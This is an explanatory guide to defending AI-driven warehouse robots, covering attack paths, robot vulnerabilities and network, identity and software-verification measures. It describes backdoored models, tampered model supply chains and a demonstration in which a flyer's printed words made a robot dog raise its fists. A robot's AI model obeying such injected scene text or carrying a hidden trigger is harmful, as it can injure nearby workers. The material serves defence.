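# Layered defence for AI-enabled robots: combining network security, model validation and runtime monitoring

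## The parts of an AI-enabled robot and what can go wrong with each

An AI-enabled robot is a machine whose movements depend at least partly on a learned model, a neural network that engineers trained on examples instead of programming rule by rule. The robot also has sensors, motors, one or more computers and usually a connection to a remote service. A fault or an attack in any of these parts can cause a wrong movement, and each protection covers only some of them. Builders therefore combine several protections in a layered defence, so that if an attack or fault gets past one, others can stop it, detect it or limit the harm.

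Defence in depth is much older than robots. Fortress builders set one wall behind another, and nuclear engineers and later network engineers adopted the principle and its name. No single protection has to be perfect, so long as one weakness does not defeat several of them at once. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robots that run on learned models, recommends this approach for robots in service, with measures including signed software, authenticated programs, encrypted messages and a divided network. It also warns that separate defences for separate parts are not enough, because a failure spreads around a loop from sensor to motor and back, and the protections have to monitor and interrupt that same loop.

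### One command, from instruction to movement

The example from here on is a warehouse robot with a wheeled base, an arm with a gripper, several cameras and a LiDAR, which measures distance with pulses of laser light. It travels at up to 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walking pace, in aisles where people also work. A vision-language-action (VLA) model on its own computer commands the arm and the base. A cloud service sends the robot tasks and software updates, and a human supervisor watches it through the same service.

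Suppose the supervisor types an instruction to bring the blue crate to the packing table. The cloud service passes the sentence to the robot's VLA model as one of its inputs. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025), a review, defines such a model as a system that requires camera images and a natural-language instruction and generates control commands directly. This definition excludes models that only pick from a list of ready-made skills. The difference matters for security because an engineer can test twenty skills one at a time but cannot list every command that a VLA model might generate.

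The model also receives the current camera images and the robot's own state. *VoxelSBFL* (2026), a paper on predicting the failures of VLA models, gives joint positions, joint velocities and gripper forces as examples of this state. From all its inputs, the model computes movements, such as target angles for the joints or a target position for the gripper. Modern models commonly compute a whole sequence of movements at once, called an "action chunk". In an example from *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the robot carries out five actions from a chunk of ten before it switches to a newer chunk, and works from an old camera image during those five.

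The model's program sends the chunk to the motors through the middleware, the software that carries messages between a robot's programs. The example robot uses ROS 2 (Robot Operating System 2), a widely used set of robot software libraries and tools that runs on top of an ordinary operating system. *Robot Operating System 2* (Macenski, Foote and colleagues, 2022) explains that its developers redesigned it from the ground up because ROS 1 lacked many features that a production robot needs. Software built on ROS forms a graph of small programs called nodes, and *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) compares this graph to a nervous system. A node publishes messages under a named topic, and other nodes subscribe to that topic. The camera node publishes images, the model's node subscribes to them and publishes actions, and the motor node subscribes to the actions.

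ROS 2 relies on separate software to transport messages, usually an implementation of the messaging standard DDS (Data Distribution Service). The ROS documentation lists several DDS products that ROS 2 can use, along with Zenoh, a different protocol. *Release Lyrical Luth*, the release notes for the current version of ROS, gives Fast DDS as the default. The example robot keeps this default.

At the far end a conventional controller takes over. If the model has commanded a gripper position, the control system first works out the joint movements that lead there, as *MANGO* (2026), a paper on testing VLA models, describes. A motor controller then carries them out. *VoxelSBFL* names the PID controller (proportional-integral-derivative) as an example. It measures the error *e* between the target and the actual position and sets the motor's effort to

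*u* = *K*ₚ*e* + *K*ᵢ∫*e* d*t* + *K*_d d*e*/d*t*,

so that the effort depends on the present error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. Engineers understand such controllers very well. But a PID controller tracks a dangerous target as accurately as a harmless one, unless somebody has added limits. The arm moves, the cameras take new images, and the loop starts again.

Every stage adds delay. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Real-Time VLAs*, measured the delays on a physical robot. About 17.7 milliseconds passed between the exposure and the camera's time stamp, and another 32.8 before the image reached the computer. The model took 61.6 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card, and the robot's motion lagged the command by 15.3. The total is about 127 milliseconds, excluding queues and transmission between computers. At full speed, the example robot covers 19 centimetres in that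 time. A faster model would reduce only the 61.6 milliseconds spent running the model.

### What a learned model changes

Robots ran loops like this long before they had learned models. *Harness Engineering for Physical AI* (Lee, Chae and Park, 2026) points out that, for a conventional component, a specification bounded the output, engineers could calculate the running time, and designers fixed the conditions in which it would work. A learned model has none of these limits built in. Its output is sampled from a probability distribution, its running time varies with the input, and the size and frequency of its messages can vary too.

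ROS 2 does not supply the missing limits. A node can check that a setting lies within a declared range when someone changes it, but no built-in mechanism applies such a check to every command that a model publishes. A DDS deadline detects that an expected message is late but does not reserve the computing time needed to send it. Lee and colleagues propose middleware that enforces such limits, but it is not yet a finished system. They exempt some designs, such as those where a learned model only estimates what is in the scene and a verified conventional controller keeps the resulting motion within bounds. This exemption does not cover the example robot, because its model generates the movements.

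Their point about computing time applies to some models much more than to others. *VLA-HWBench* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) timed 18 openly available VLA models, in 19 configurations, on a Jetson AGX Thor, a computer small enough to ride on a robot. One computation took between 77 milliseconds and 6.3 seconds. The number of parameters explained at most 15% of the variation, while the number of steps a model performs one after another explained far more. Across 24 different images from one task, computing time varied by 12 to 122% for the four configurations whose output length depends on the scene. Builders therefore get more predictable timing from a model with a fixed number of steps, and have to plan for slow cases if the model writes out its reasoning first.

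Speeding up a model can change its behaviour. Xu and colleagues cut the inference time of π0.5, a popular model, from 318 to 44 milliseconds with faster software and less precise arithmetic. One of the steps, compilation, changed the model's actions and could flip a gripper command from one state to the other, so tests of the slower version don't fully cover the faster one.

Wen and colleagues give a formula for the average age of the information behind a robot's movements. If the robot executes *H* actions from each chunk, and one computation lasts as long as *L* actions, the average age is (*H* − 1)/2 + *L* actions. With five actions per chunk, 50 milliseconds per action and a computation of 100 milliseconds, the average age is four actions, or 200 milliseconds. If the example robot keeps moving while its model computes, it travels 30 centimetres in that time, not counting camera and motor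 delays.

In their simulated tests, the objects moved at 0.1 metres per second, a fifteenth of the example robot's top speed. A delay of 100 milliseconds cut the success rate from 71.5% to 40.5% in one task, but only from 86.5% to 74.0% in another. Outdated images reduced success in tasks that need precision, while pauses to wait for the model disrupted tasks that need continuous motion. The benchmark measures only task success, so it does not show whether delays would cause injuries. But success rates fell without any tampering with messages or models. An attacker who can only slow down the computer or the network may therefore be able to disrupt the robot's work, and Feng and colleagues cite experiments in which small delays pushed a system off course without triggering its fail-safe mechanisms.

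The model's output also moves a machine, so unlike a chatbot's mistake, a robot's mistake can have physical effects before a person notices it. If the example robot wrongly shifts a crate, the next camera image shows the crate in its new place and the model computes its next movement from that image, so small errors can build on one another. This can happen without an attacker. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which reports experience with a real industrial arm, repeats an earlier survey's finding that most of these systems perform well only under constrained conditions, and a warehouse with people in it is only loosely constrained.

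### Safety and security

In a robot, safety (freedom from harm by faults and accidents) overlaps with security (protection against deliberate interference). Chinese has a single word for both, *anquan*, as Feng and colleagues note.

A LiDAR measures distance by timing a pulse of light on its way to an object and back. The distance is half the travel time multiplied by the speed of light, so an echo after 67 nanoseconds means an object is ten metres away, and an echo after 13 nanoseconds means it is two metres away. Suppose the example robot is carrying a crate down an empty aisle when its LiDAR registers a false echo at 13 nanoseconds. The software places an obstacle two metres ahead, the robot brakes hard, and the crate slides out of the gripper towards somebody's feet. A stray reflection or a person with a laser could have produced the echo. Feng and colleagues use these two causes to point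 out that both can lead to the same perception error and the same injury.

Whether a false reading comes from an accident or an attack still matters when designing the defence. Stray reflections occur at a rate that tests can estimate, and a second LiDAR mounted elsewhere will seldom show the same false object at the same moment. An attacker can choose the moment, try repeatedly and may target both sensors, so a good accident record is weak evidence about attacks. Encryption does nothing about a dirty lens, and it can make the robot less safe, because encrypting and authenticating messages adds a delay that may be too long for a fast control loop.

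Because of this overlap, Feng and colleagues widen the word "safety" to cover both faults and attacks. That suits a survey, but a builder does better with separate terms for the two, because evidence that a robot can handle one is weak evidence that it can handle the other.

### Four layers, and where the protections sit

Feng and colleagues divide a robot and its surroundings into four layers to track where things go wrong. The table applies these layers to the example robot.

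| Layer | Parts of the example robot | A fault | An attack | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Physical interaction | Cameras, LiDAR, motors, brakes, battery | Worn gripper, drifting calibration | False signals fed to a sensor | Runtime: limits and stops close to the motors |
| 2. System and middleware | Operating system, drivers, ROS 2, DDS | Lost messages, clocks that disagree | A rogue program that publishes motor commands | Middleware: proof of identity, access rules, encryption |
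| 3. Algorithm and decision | VLA model, planning, motion control | A misread scene | A backdoor in the model | Model: validation before installation; runtime: monitoring |
| 4. Cloud and data | Update service, supervision, training data | A corrupted or incompatible update | A malicious update or task | Network: guarded connections, signed updates |

A backdoor is behaviour hidden in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a particular object on a shelf. Model validation means checking a model's origin, integrity and behaviour before anyone installs it. A runtime monitor watches the robot during operation and reports signs of attack or error. It spans several rows of the table because it may have to compare an image from layer 1 with a message from layer 2 and a command from layer 3. The network spans several rows too, since it also links the robot's own computers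 to one another.

The borders between the layers need as much attention as the layers themselves. Device drivers and motor cabling connect layer 1 to layer 2, ROS 2 topics connect layer 2 to layer 3, and remote connections and update channels connect layer 3 to layer 4. Each border can serve as a trust boundary, where data or commands pass between parts that should not trust each other without a check. A motor command can have the right format and arrive on the right topic but still be unsafe when a person is in front of the robot, so checking the format alone is not enough.

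*SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 96 papers on the security and privacy of such robots, instead separates the model, the robot's internal machinery, the supporting ecosystem, and the effects on society and regulation. It classifies each threat by where it enters, so a model with a backdoor counts as a model problem even though the harm occurs at the robot's arm. This is a sensible way to sort papers, but the scheme of Feng and colleagues is more useful for building a defence because its boundaries fall where messages pass and where an engineer can insert a check.

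They do not claim this is the only good division, and they describe the borders as logical ones that need not match any physical separation. On the example robot, for instance, the VLA model and the middleware run on the same computer, so an intruder who gains full control of that computer has access to both sides of the border between layers 2 and 3.

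## Tracing attack paths and choosing what each layer must do

Engineers begin with a threat analysis because a builder who starts by buying protections can easily cover one danger several times and miss another. The analysis lists what must not happen, where an attacker or an error could enter, and which steps lead from there to the harm. An attack path is the sequence of steps from an attacker's first access to a physical effect. Once the paths are written down, the builder can check which of them each protection would interrupt.

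### What must not happen, and where it could start

The unacceptable outcomes for the example robot include the base driving into a person or pinning someone against a shelf, the arm striking somebody or crushing a hand, and the gripper dropping a crate on someone's feet. It is also unacceptable for the robot to halt across a fire exit or keep moving after the supervisor has told it to stop. An unwanted stop in an empty aisle is not counted as unacceptable because it only wastes time.

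The assets are the things an attacker would need to cause one of these outcomes: the ability to command the motors or block a stop, the model file, the supervisor's account, and the keys programs use to prove their identity. The camera images and the warehouse map are also assets, although their theft harms privacy more than physical safety.

An attacker could enter through the warehouse Wi-Fi, a network socket on the robot, any Bluetooth link the manufacturer uses for set-up, the cloud accounts, the update service, or a third-party software package. The cameras and the LiDAR are also entry points, because they take in whatever anyone puts in front of them, and disabling them would blind the robot. *SoK: Cybersecurity Assessment of Humanoid Ecosystem* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025) calls human-shaped robots "perimeter-less assets" because strangers can walk up to them. A wheeled robot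 in a busy aisle has much the same problem.

The trust boundaries lie between these entry points and the motors. Surve and colleagues recommend that each interface control who may communicate and what they may send, enforce safe bounds on what is sent, and keep a record. For the example robot, that means the following checks.

| Trust boundary | What crosses it | What a check has to establish |
|---|---|---|
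| Cloud service to robot | Tasks, updates | Whether an authorised person sent this, and may command this robot |
| Warehouse network to robot | Connections from other machines | Whether this machine may connect at all |
| One ROS 2 program to another | Images, robot state, actions | Whether this program may publish on this topic |
| Scene to model | Objects, printed words | Whether this is part of the scenery or somebody's attempt to give an order |
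| Model to motor controller | Target positions, speeds | Whether the movement is safe with people where they are now |

Passwords, keys and access rules can verify who sent a command, but they can't determine whether a printed sign is an order or whether a movement is safe.

### Five paths to a wrong movement

Suppose malware infects an office computer in the warehouse that shares a network with the robot. An intruder can then use that computer to try every network service the robot offers. One flawed service may be enough to let the intruder get onto the robot's computer and publish motor commands in the model's place.

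A flaw of this kind in PolyScope 5, the software that runs Universal Robots' collaborative arms, became public in 2026. According to TechRadar's *Vulnerable robot controllers could threaten worker safety*, anyone who could reach one network port could run commands on the arm's controller without logging in, provided the owner had switched on the service that used that port. The flaw scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity. Universal Robots released a patch and pointed out that company firewalls normally block access from the internet. This does not stop an attack from an infected computer on the factory floor, which is already behind the firewall.

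Two 2020 entries in a public vulnerability catalogue show how deep such an intruder could get. GCVE's *CVE-2020-10271* (2020) concerns MiR mobile robots that exposed their internal ROS messaging on every network interface, including poorly secured wireless ones. GCVE's *CVE-2020-10276* (2020) concerns default credentials on a mobile robot's safety controller, which an intruder could use to disable safety features. The second flaw is more worrying for a layered defence, because the safety controller should limit the harm after everything else has failed.

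The human supervisor may not be a dependable last resort either, because a stop command that travels over the same network as the attack may never arrive. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) describes three flaws that Spanish researchers found in the controller app of the Vision 60, a four-legged robot that armed forces use. One would let an intruder on the same network lock the legitimate operator out of the controls.

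An attacker who steals the supervisor's cloud password can give the robot a task remotely, without forging a message or breaking any software. The cloud service passes the task on over its usual encrypted connection, and the robot carries it out.

Sometimes an attacker doesn't need to steal a password, because the service grants too much access. In February 2026, engineer Sammy Azdoufal tried to steer his DJI robot vacuum with a game controller and found that he could control about 6,700 DJI vacuums around the world, according to SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums*. Shark's vacuums had a similar fault. An attacker could use a digital certificate taken from one machine to command others in the same cloud region, until the company corrected its server permissions in July 2026.

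Yarbo's robotic lawnmowers are more dangerous because they have blades and weigh over 90 kilograms. SlashGear's *Attack Of The Killer Lawnmowers* describes how the researcher Andreas Makris found the same root password, which gives full control, on all of them. If an owner changed it, the next update changed it back. One owner, a retired network architect, had put his mower on a separate guest network with its own filters, but a reporter still found his house through the mower. Separating networks protects a robot from neighbouring devices but leaves its connection to the manufacturer open.

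On the third path, the attacker changes a model or a software package before it reaches the robot. Suppose the builder downloads an open VLA model, trains it further and hands it to the update service, which signs the file. The signature proves only that nobody has altered the file since it was signed, so it would still be valid if somebody had planted a backdoor before the download. Surve and colleagues cite demonstrated supply-chain attacks on vision-language models for robotic manipulation. A tampered package can be cruder than a backdoored model, such as a camera driver that also publishes motor commands without needing a trigger.

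An attacker can mislead a robot with an object or written instruction in the scene, without access to any computer. At a security conference in Taiwan, the company VicOne showed a robot dog running a VLA model with two trained reactions: it took up a fighting stance at a picture of a boxer and made a heart gesture at a picture of a smiling woman. iThome's *When Physical AI Becomes Reality, a Flyer Can Make a Robot Throw Punches* (2026, in Chinese) reports that the dog raised its fists when researchers covered the picture of the woman with a conference flyer, which had large bold words about fighting stances and detecting hostility. This was a stage demonstration by a company that sells robot security. It shows that the effect is possible but gives little idea of how often it would work on another robot.

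The underlying weakness is already known from software. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI programs that act on their own, describes how text hidden in a web page or document can hijack such a program because the boundary between data and instructions becomes blurred. A VLA model processes its instruction and any words in the camera image with the same network, so a notice taped to a shelf might compete with the supervisor's order.

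The last path is an ordinary model error, with no attacker involved. A worker in blue gloves reaches for a blue crate, the model mistakes a glove for the crate's edge, and the gripper closes. Security exercises tend to leave this path out. VicOne built a robot-hacking contest for the DEF CON 34 conference with missions in six areas, from prompt injection to firmware, and all of them involve deliberate interference. An ordinary error requires no skill or motive, so a fleet that operates long enough will probably experience one before it experiences an attack.

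### Which layer can see which path

The next table shows how each layer of the defence acts on these paths. These layers are different from the four layers of robot parts described earlier. "Prevents" means that the layer can stop the path before the robot moves wrongly, "detects" means that it can raise an alarm, and "limits" means that it can reduce the harm. A tampered model and a tampered package have separate rows because different layers catch them. The entries are engineering judgements about the example robot, not measurements.

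| Path | Network, computers and accounts | Middleware access rules | Model validation | Runtime monitor | Limits near the motors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder on the local network | Prevents, if unneeded services are off and the rest patched | Prevents, until the intruder holds a trusted program's keys | Cannot see | Detects odd commands, unless the intruder switches it off | Limits, if the intruder cannot reach it |
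| Misused cloud account | Prevents, if each account has narrow rights | Cannot see | Cannot see | Detects tasks that break site rules | Limits |
| Tampered model | Prevents changes in transit, cannot see earlier ones | Cannot see | Prevents some, if tests reveal the backdoor | Detects some wrong movements | Limits |
| Tampered software package | Prevents changes in transit, cannot see earlier ones | Limits what the package can publish | Cannot see | Detects odd commands | Limits, if the package cannot reach it |
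| Misleading object or text | Cannot see | Cannot see | Prevents some, if tests include similar scenes | Detects some wrong movements | Limits |
| Ordinary model error | Cannot see | Cannot see | Prevents some | Detects some wrong movements | Limits |

The blind cells matter most. In the flyer example, the camera is genuine, its program has permission to publish images, and the image is accurate because the flyer was there. Encryption keeps the image intact on its way to the model, but it cannot detect the attack because it does not check what the image shows.

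Model validation has the opposite weakness. Engineers can test a model for weeks and install exactly the file they tested, but an intruder who later seizes the computer can replace the file, or leave it alone and publish other commands on the same topic. In either case, the tested model no longer controls the robot, so the test results don't show how the robot will behave. Middleware access rules fail in a similar way when someone misuses the cloud account, because the rules allow the cloud program to send tasks.

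Blind cells also spoil the simplest argument for adding layers. If a layer stops a fraction *p* of the attempts on some path, and the layers fail independently of one another, the share of attempts that gets past all of them is

(1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ).

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five layers stops nine in ten attempts on any path it covers. If all five cover a path, one attempt in 100,000 gets through. Only three layers cover the flyer's path, and *p* is zero for the other two, so the flyer gets through once in 1,000 attempts. Better encryption would not change that figure. Real layers seldom fail independently, so more attempts would get through in practice.

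No cell in the last column reads "cannot see", so if a robot can have only one layer, it should be limits near the motors. These limits are not enough on their own, though. A cap on speed and force does not stop a robot from rolling slowly into a fire exit and staying there. A limit that depends on where people are standing also needs sensors, and if it uses the same cameras as the model, the same trick may work on both. An intruder may also be able to reach the limiter itself, as the default credentials of 2020 suggest.

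The builder can also use each column to work out what a layer must do. Network and account security has to keep outsiders out of the robot's services and restrict what each account can ask of each robot. Middleware rules have to ensure that only the model's program can publish movements. Validation has to look for backdoors and bad reactions to misleading scenes, as well as measure ordinary success. The monitor has to compare commands with the scene, because identity checks don't. The limits belong on separate hardware with separate credentials, because they have to hold even when an attacker controls the robot's main computer.

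### The Unitree G1 flaws of August 2026

On 27 August 2026 the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published two ways to take over the Unitree G1 EDU, a humanoid robot. Both give root access to the computer that runs its locomotion. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) treats them as independent routes, although they share a component.

That component is a program called chat_go, which Fakti.bg's *Serious security flaw in humanoid robots could lead to a "machine uprising"* identifies as the robot's artificial intelligence module. A flaw in how chat_go handled files let an attacker reach another program that runs commands with full rights. *Hacking Unitree G1 humanoid robots* (Laskov, 2026) notes that the attacker has to be close, because the attack requires an Ethernet cable or a connection to the robot's own Wi-Fi.

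The other route starts over Bluetooth and chains several weaknesses. The robot accepted the first set-up messages from any nearby device without pairing. Later steps required a secret key, but Unitree's cloud service gave a robot's key to any logged-in customer without checking that the customer owned the robot. According to the Russian magazine Хакер, Laflamme used the key to make the robot join a Wi-Fi network he controlled, used the chat component's flaw to obtain information from inside the robot, and then exploited a memory error in the set-up software.

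The computer he reached controls the motors, the camera and the speaker, so Хакер equates root access to it with control of the whole robot. Laflamme reproduced the flaws on four robots and listed firmware versions 1.4.5 to 1.5.2 as affected. He also showed that a compromised G1 could attack another over Bluetooth, though he tried this only with two robots in one room. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), the Spanish cybersecurity agency's record of the Bluetooth flaw, rates it high in severity and classifies it as missing authentication for a critical function.

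This attack spans more than one row of the table. It started within radio range, as a local intruder would, and then went through a cloud service. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) traces the chain through Bluetooth, the cloud, the mobile app and the firmware. A builder who handles the rows one at a time, perhaps with a different team for each, could miss a path that crosses them.

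A defender can stop a chained attack by breaking one link. Mandatory pairing would have stopped strangers at the first message. An ownership check in the cloud would have kept them from getting the key, and Unitree added one in July 2026, before Laflamme published. An attacker now needs an account bound to the target robot, or a key obtained earlier. But the check does not block the route through the cable or the robot's Wi-Fi, which does not use the cloud. Confining the chat component, so that a flaw in it could not lead to full rights, would have helped against both routes.

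The results for the other layers match the table. Model validation tests the AI model's behaviour, so it would have missed this flaw, which was in the program around the model. Encrypting messages between the robot's programs would not have stopped an attacker with root access, who can use the programs' own keys and switch off a monitor on the same computer. Limits on separate hardware could still have capped the joints' speed and force.

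It is less clear whether the firmware has been fixed. At the end of August, The Hacker News could not verify which version, if any, contained the fixes. By December, Modern Robotics & A.I. had reported Laflamme as saying that Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September and that it reportedly blocks the chain, although he had not checked this himself. Owners should install it, but they can't yet treat the fix as independently confirmed.

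In September 2025 Makris, who later examined the lawnmowers, and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth interface for setting up Wi-Fi on four Unitree models, including the G1. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reports that they too warned that one infected robot could infect others. NVD's *CVE-2025-35027*, the United States government's record of the flaw, shows that the injected commands ran with root rights. Less than a year later, Laflamme found a different error in the same set-up route with the same result. Patching both errors does not change the underlying design, in which software that accepts input from strangers within radio range also runs with full rights over the robot. In a threat analysis, that would count as a badly placed trust boundary even if no one had yet found an error in the code.

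### Counting flaws and scoring robots

One robot can't show how common such weaknesses are. On 2 December 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON conference, opened a public database of disclosed flaws in robots, drones and their AI software. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports the first analysis of the database, using data up to 16 November. Of 1,134 assessed records, 897 (79.1%) describe flaws that an attacker can exploit over a network or from nearby, for instance over Bluetooth. Only eight describe flaws that require someone to touch the hardware.

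The group found confirmed evidence of a fix for 127 (49.8%) of the 255 records that concern robots specifically, compared with 90% for AI software. An attacker could exploit 167 of them over a network without logging in or needing any action by the user. The group judged that 81 could have serious effects on physical safety, but stresses that this is its own analysis, not a record of proven attacks.

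These figures support putting network and account security early in the work. The database counts flaws, not attacks, so the figures don't show that 79% of attacks on robots come over a network. Most of the cases above also come from researchers. TechRadar mentions no known exploitation of the Universal Robots flaw, and Surve and colleagues knew of no major public attack on a humanoid when they wrote.

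The counts also depend on where people look. In 2017, one research project at the security company IOActive found nearly 50 vulnerabilities in just over a dozen robots, according to the company's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026). A robot with no recorded vulnerabilities may be secure, or nobody may have tested it. In *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database (RVD)*, Mayoral Vilches, Usategui San Juan and colleagues (2019) proposed a specialised database because they found general ones inadequate for robots. A specialised database helps with coverage, but it can't show how many robots are in use or what share of them an attacker could reach.

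The entries are also not equal units, since INCIBE's single record for the G1's Bluetooth flaw covers several chained weaknesses. Fixes may exist for the other 128 robot records even though none has been confirmed, and a confirmed fix protects only the robots whose owners have installed it. A builder who set priorities by these counts would neglect a robot's ordinary misreading of a scene, which isn't a software flaw that someone can file and patch. The source also has an interest. According to CTFtime, researchers from VicOne's laboratory organise the community's hacking events, and VicOne helped to build the database.

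Surve and colleagues instead tried to score whole robots. They selected 89 of 530 papers found in four academic databases and extracted 39 attacks and 35 defences. They sorted these into seven layers, from the physical body to the social interface, and built a 1,365-cell matrix of every attack against every defence. They then used a risk-weighted score to measure how mature a robot's security is. Three commercial robots, Pepper, the G1 EDU and Digit, scored between 39.9% and 79.5%.

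About a third of the papers that Surve and colleagues reviewed dealt with ROS and DDS security, while only a few examined attacks that cross from one layer to another. Researchers usually test defences against false sensor signals on one type of attack at a time, and few defences protect the interface between people and robots. Surve and colleagues want defences that depend on one another across the layers, including checks on sensor data before any planning starts and hard limits at the control level.

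A score of 79.5% rates a robot's defences, not the share of attacks they would stop. The study tested the scoring with Monte Carlo analysis, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly varied inputs. This can show that a score is stable, but only a comparison with real break-ins could show that it predicts them. An overall percentage can also hide an open attack path. The G1 EDU was among the robots scored in 2025, and the route that Laflamme found needed only one unbroken chain, however well the robot's other defences scored.

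## Protecting the network, the robot's computers and the cloud account

A builder can stop many multi-stage attacks at the first stage by leaving an intruder nothing to connect to. The steps below start with the robot's sockets and radios and work inwards to its motors, because each step makes the next one easier. For example, disabling a service removes the need to write firewall rules for it.

### Listing the interfaces and closing the unused ones

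A robot's manual may omit some of the services it offers, so the builder also logs in and lists the ports on which the robot's programs accept connections. A scan from a second machine on every network the robot can join shows which of these ports an outsider can reach, and a phone can search for Bluetooth signals. The finished list for the example robot might look like this:

| Interface | Who needs it | Decision |
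|---|---|---|
| Warehouse Wi-Fi | The robot, for tasks and supervision | Keep, with tight limits on incoming connections |
| Bluetooth set-up | The installer, once | Switch off after installation |
| Ethernet service socket | A technician, during repairs | Lock the cover and disable the socket between repairs |
| Web control page | A technician | Keep for one maintenance computer, with a personal login |
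| Remote-control service for factory machines | Nobody in this warehouse | Switch off |
| ROS 2 message ports | Programs on the robot | Close to the warehouse network |
| USB sockets | Nobody in normal operation | Block |

Laflamme entered the Unitree G1 through its Bluetooth set-up function, so Bluetooth set-up deserves as much care as the Wi-Fi. An update can reopen a closed service, which is one reason to repeat the scan after each update.

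Universal Robots' arms have a remote-control service, the Dashboard Server, like the one in the table. The company's advisory, *CVE-2026-8153* (2026), traces the controller flaw described earlier to this service. The Dashboard Server passed text from the network to the operating system without making it safe first, so an outsider could insert commands. Owners who had switched the service off because nothing used it were protected from remote attack through the flaw before anyone discovered it.

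Version 5.25.1 of the software fixes the error. For owners who can't update at once, the maker recommends disabling the service or restricting access to trusted machines. Restricting access is weaker, because malware on a trusted machine can still reach the service.

### Dividing the site into zones

Owners who need such a service have to control which machines can reach it. ISA/IEC 62443, a series of standards for the security of industrial control systems, prescribes grouping equipment with similar security needs into zones. Zones exchange data only through controlled connections called conduits. Business computers and safety equipment belong in separate zones.

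Suppose the warehouse has 200 office computers and 20 robots on one undivided network. Any of the 219 other devices can then try to connect to a given robot, so an infected office laptop can repeatedly probe the robot's ports. The builder moves the robots into one zone and a maintenance computer into another, with a firewall that allows only listed connections. A robot may open an encrypted connection to the cloud service, and the maintenance computer may open a robot's control page while a technician has a repair job open. The firewall and the Wi-Fi access points block everything else, including traffic between robots. The maintenance computer is then the only device on the site that can open a connection to a robot, and a compromised robot can't infect its neighbours over this network.

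CISA, the United States cybersecurity agency, gives similar advice in *Universal Robots Polyscope 5* (2026), its advisory on the same flaw. It tells owners to put control systems behind firewalls and isolate them from business networks. For remote access it suggests a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted tunnel into the site, but warns that a VPN is only as secure as the devices connected to it. If the manufacturer's technician connects from an infected laptop, the tunnel carries the attack past the firewall. In the example warehouse, the tunnel therefore ends at the maintenance computer, and the supervisor opens it only during a job.

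CISA also asks owners to analyse the impact of such measures before adopting them. In the warehouse, the supervisor's stop command reaches the robot through the cloud connection. A firewall that silently drops idle connections could block that command, so the builder has to test it with the final firewall rules in place.

A site firewall can't stop an attacker who connects directly to a robot's own Wi-Fi. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), an advisory on the military robot mentioned earlier, reports that the robot's control page required no login, so anyone connected to its internal Wi-Fi could watch its cameras, steer it, manage its sensors and operate its emergency stop. INCIBE knew of no solution in July 2026, and Modern Robotics & A.I. had no fix to report in December. Until there is one, owners have to keep strangers off that Wi-Fi.

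### Giving each robot and person a separate identity

A login would have kept strangers off the Vision 60's control page, but the advisory's other two flaws need further measures. One let a modified app join the operator's session unnoticed and partly interact with the robot. The other could lock the operator out, and it arose because the messages carried no proof of who had sent them or that they were unaltered.

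On the example robot, each technician has a personal account, and the robot accepts only one controlling session at a time. Each message *m* carries a counter *n* and a code

*t* = MAC*ₖ*(*n*, *m*),

where MAC stands for message authentication code and *k* is a secret key that only the two ends hold. The robot recomputes the code and rejects the message if the result differs or if the counter has not increased. Standard encrypted connections include a check of this kind, so the builder doesn't have to invent one. It stops an attacker from altering or replaying a command, though not from blocking it. The robot therefore also needs a rule for silence, such as slowing to a stop when the connection fails.

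The robot also has to prove its identity to the cloud service. Shark's vacuums did this with genuine digital certificates. According to Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*, an attacker could use one vacuum's certificate to command others because SharkNinja had never limited each certificate to its own vacuum. Rogerson (2026), in *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum*, quotes a security tester who called this a "classic authentication-versus-authorisation failure", meaning that the system confirmed a device's identity (authentication) but did not properly limit what the device could do (authorisation).

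The researcher, who publishes as tokay0, watched one cloud region for 24 hours and counted 1,517,605 serial numbers, of which 673,816 answered a command probe. The count suggests how many machines one stolen certificate might have reached, but he took control only of vacuums he had bought himself, so it doesn't show that all the others would have accepted his commands.

The missing rule is that a robot can use a message channel only if the channel belongs to that robot. The example robot's cloud service applies this rule to all 20 robots in the fleet. Each robot also generates its private key inside a chip that never releases it. An intruder who controls one robot can still use its key, but only to act as that robot, and the service can revoke the key without stopping the other 19.

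Not every maker gives each robot its own key. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026) contrasts Boston Dynamics' Spot, which has keys for each device, with Unitree models that have had flaws involving credentials shared across a fleet. The comparison relies on public documents, so it may miss protections that the makers haven't described.

Shark owners could not fix the fault themselves, because SharkNinja manages the permissions in its own cloud account. tokay0 says he reported the flaw on 1 March 2026, and Rogerson dates the fix to 20 July. SharkNinja told Tom's Hardware that it had "completely addressed" the vulnerability. Before buying, a warehouse operator can check for this fault by asking the supplier to try to command one test robot with another's credentials.

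The supervisor's account needs narrow permissions too. It can send a fixed set of tasks to robots at this site, but it can't install software or create new accounts. Logging in requires a hardware key as well as a password. An attacker who takes over an open session could still send a robot into a crowded aisle, but could not replace its model.

### Verifying software at start-up and at every update

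Access rules are of little use if an intruder can replace the software that enforces them, so the robot checks its software each time it starts. The manufacturer computes a hash of each file, a short number that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs the hash with a private key. The robot recomputes the hash and checks the signature with the matching public key.

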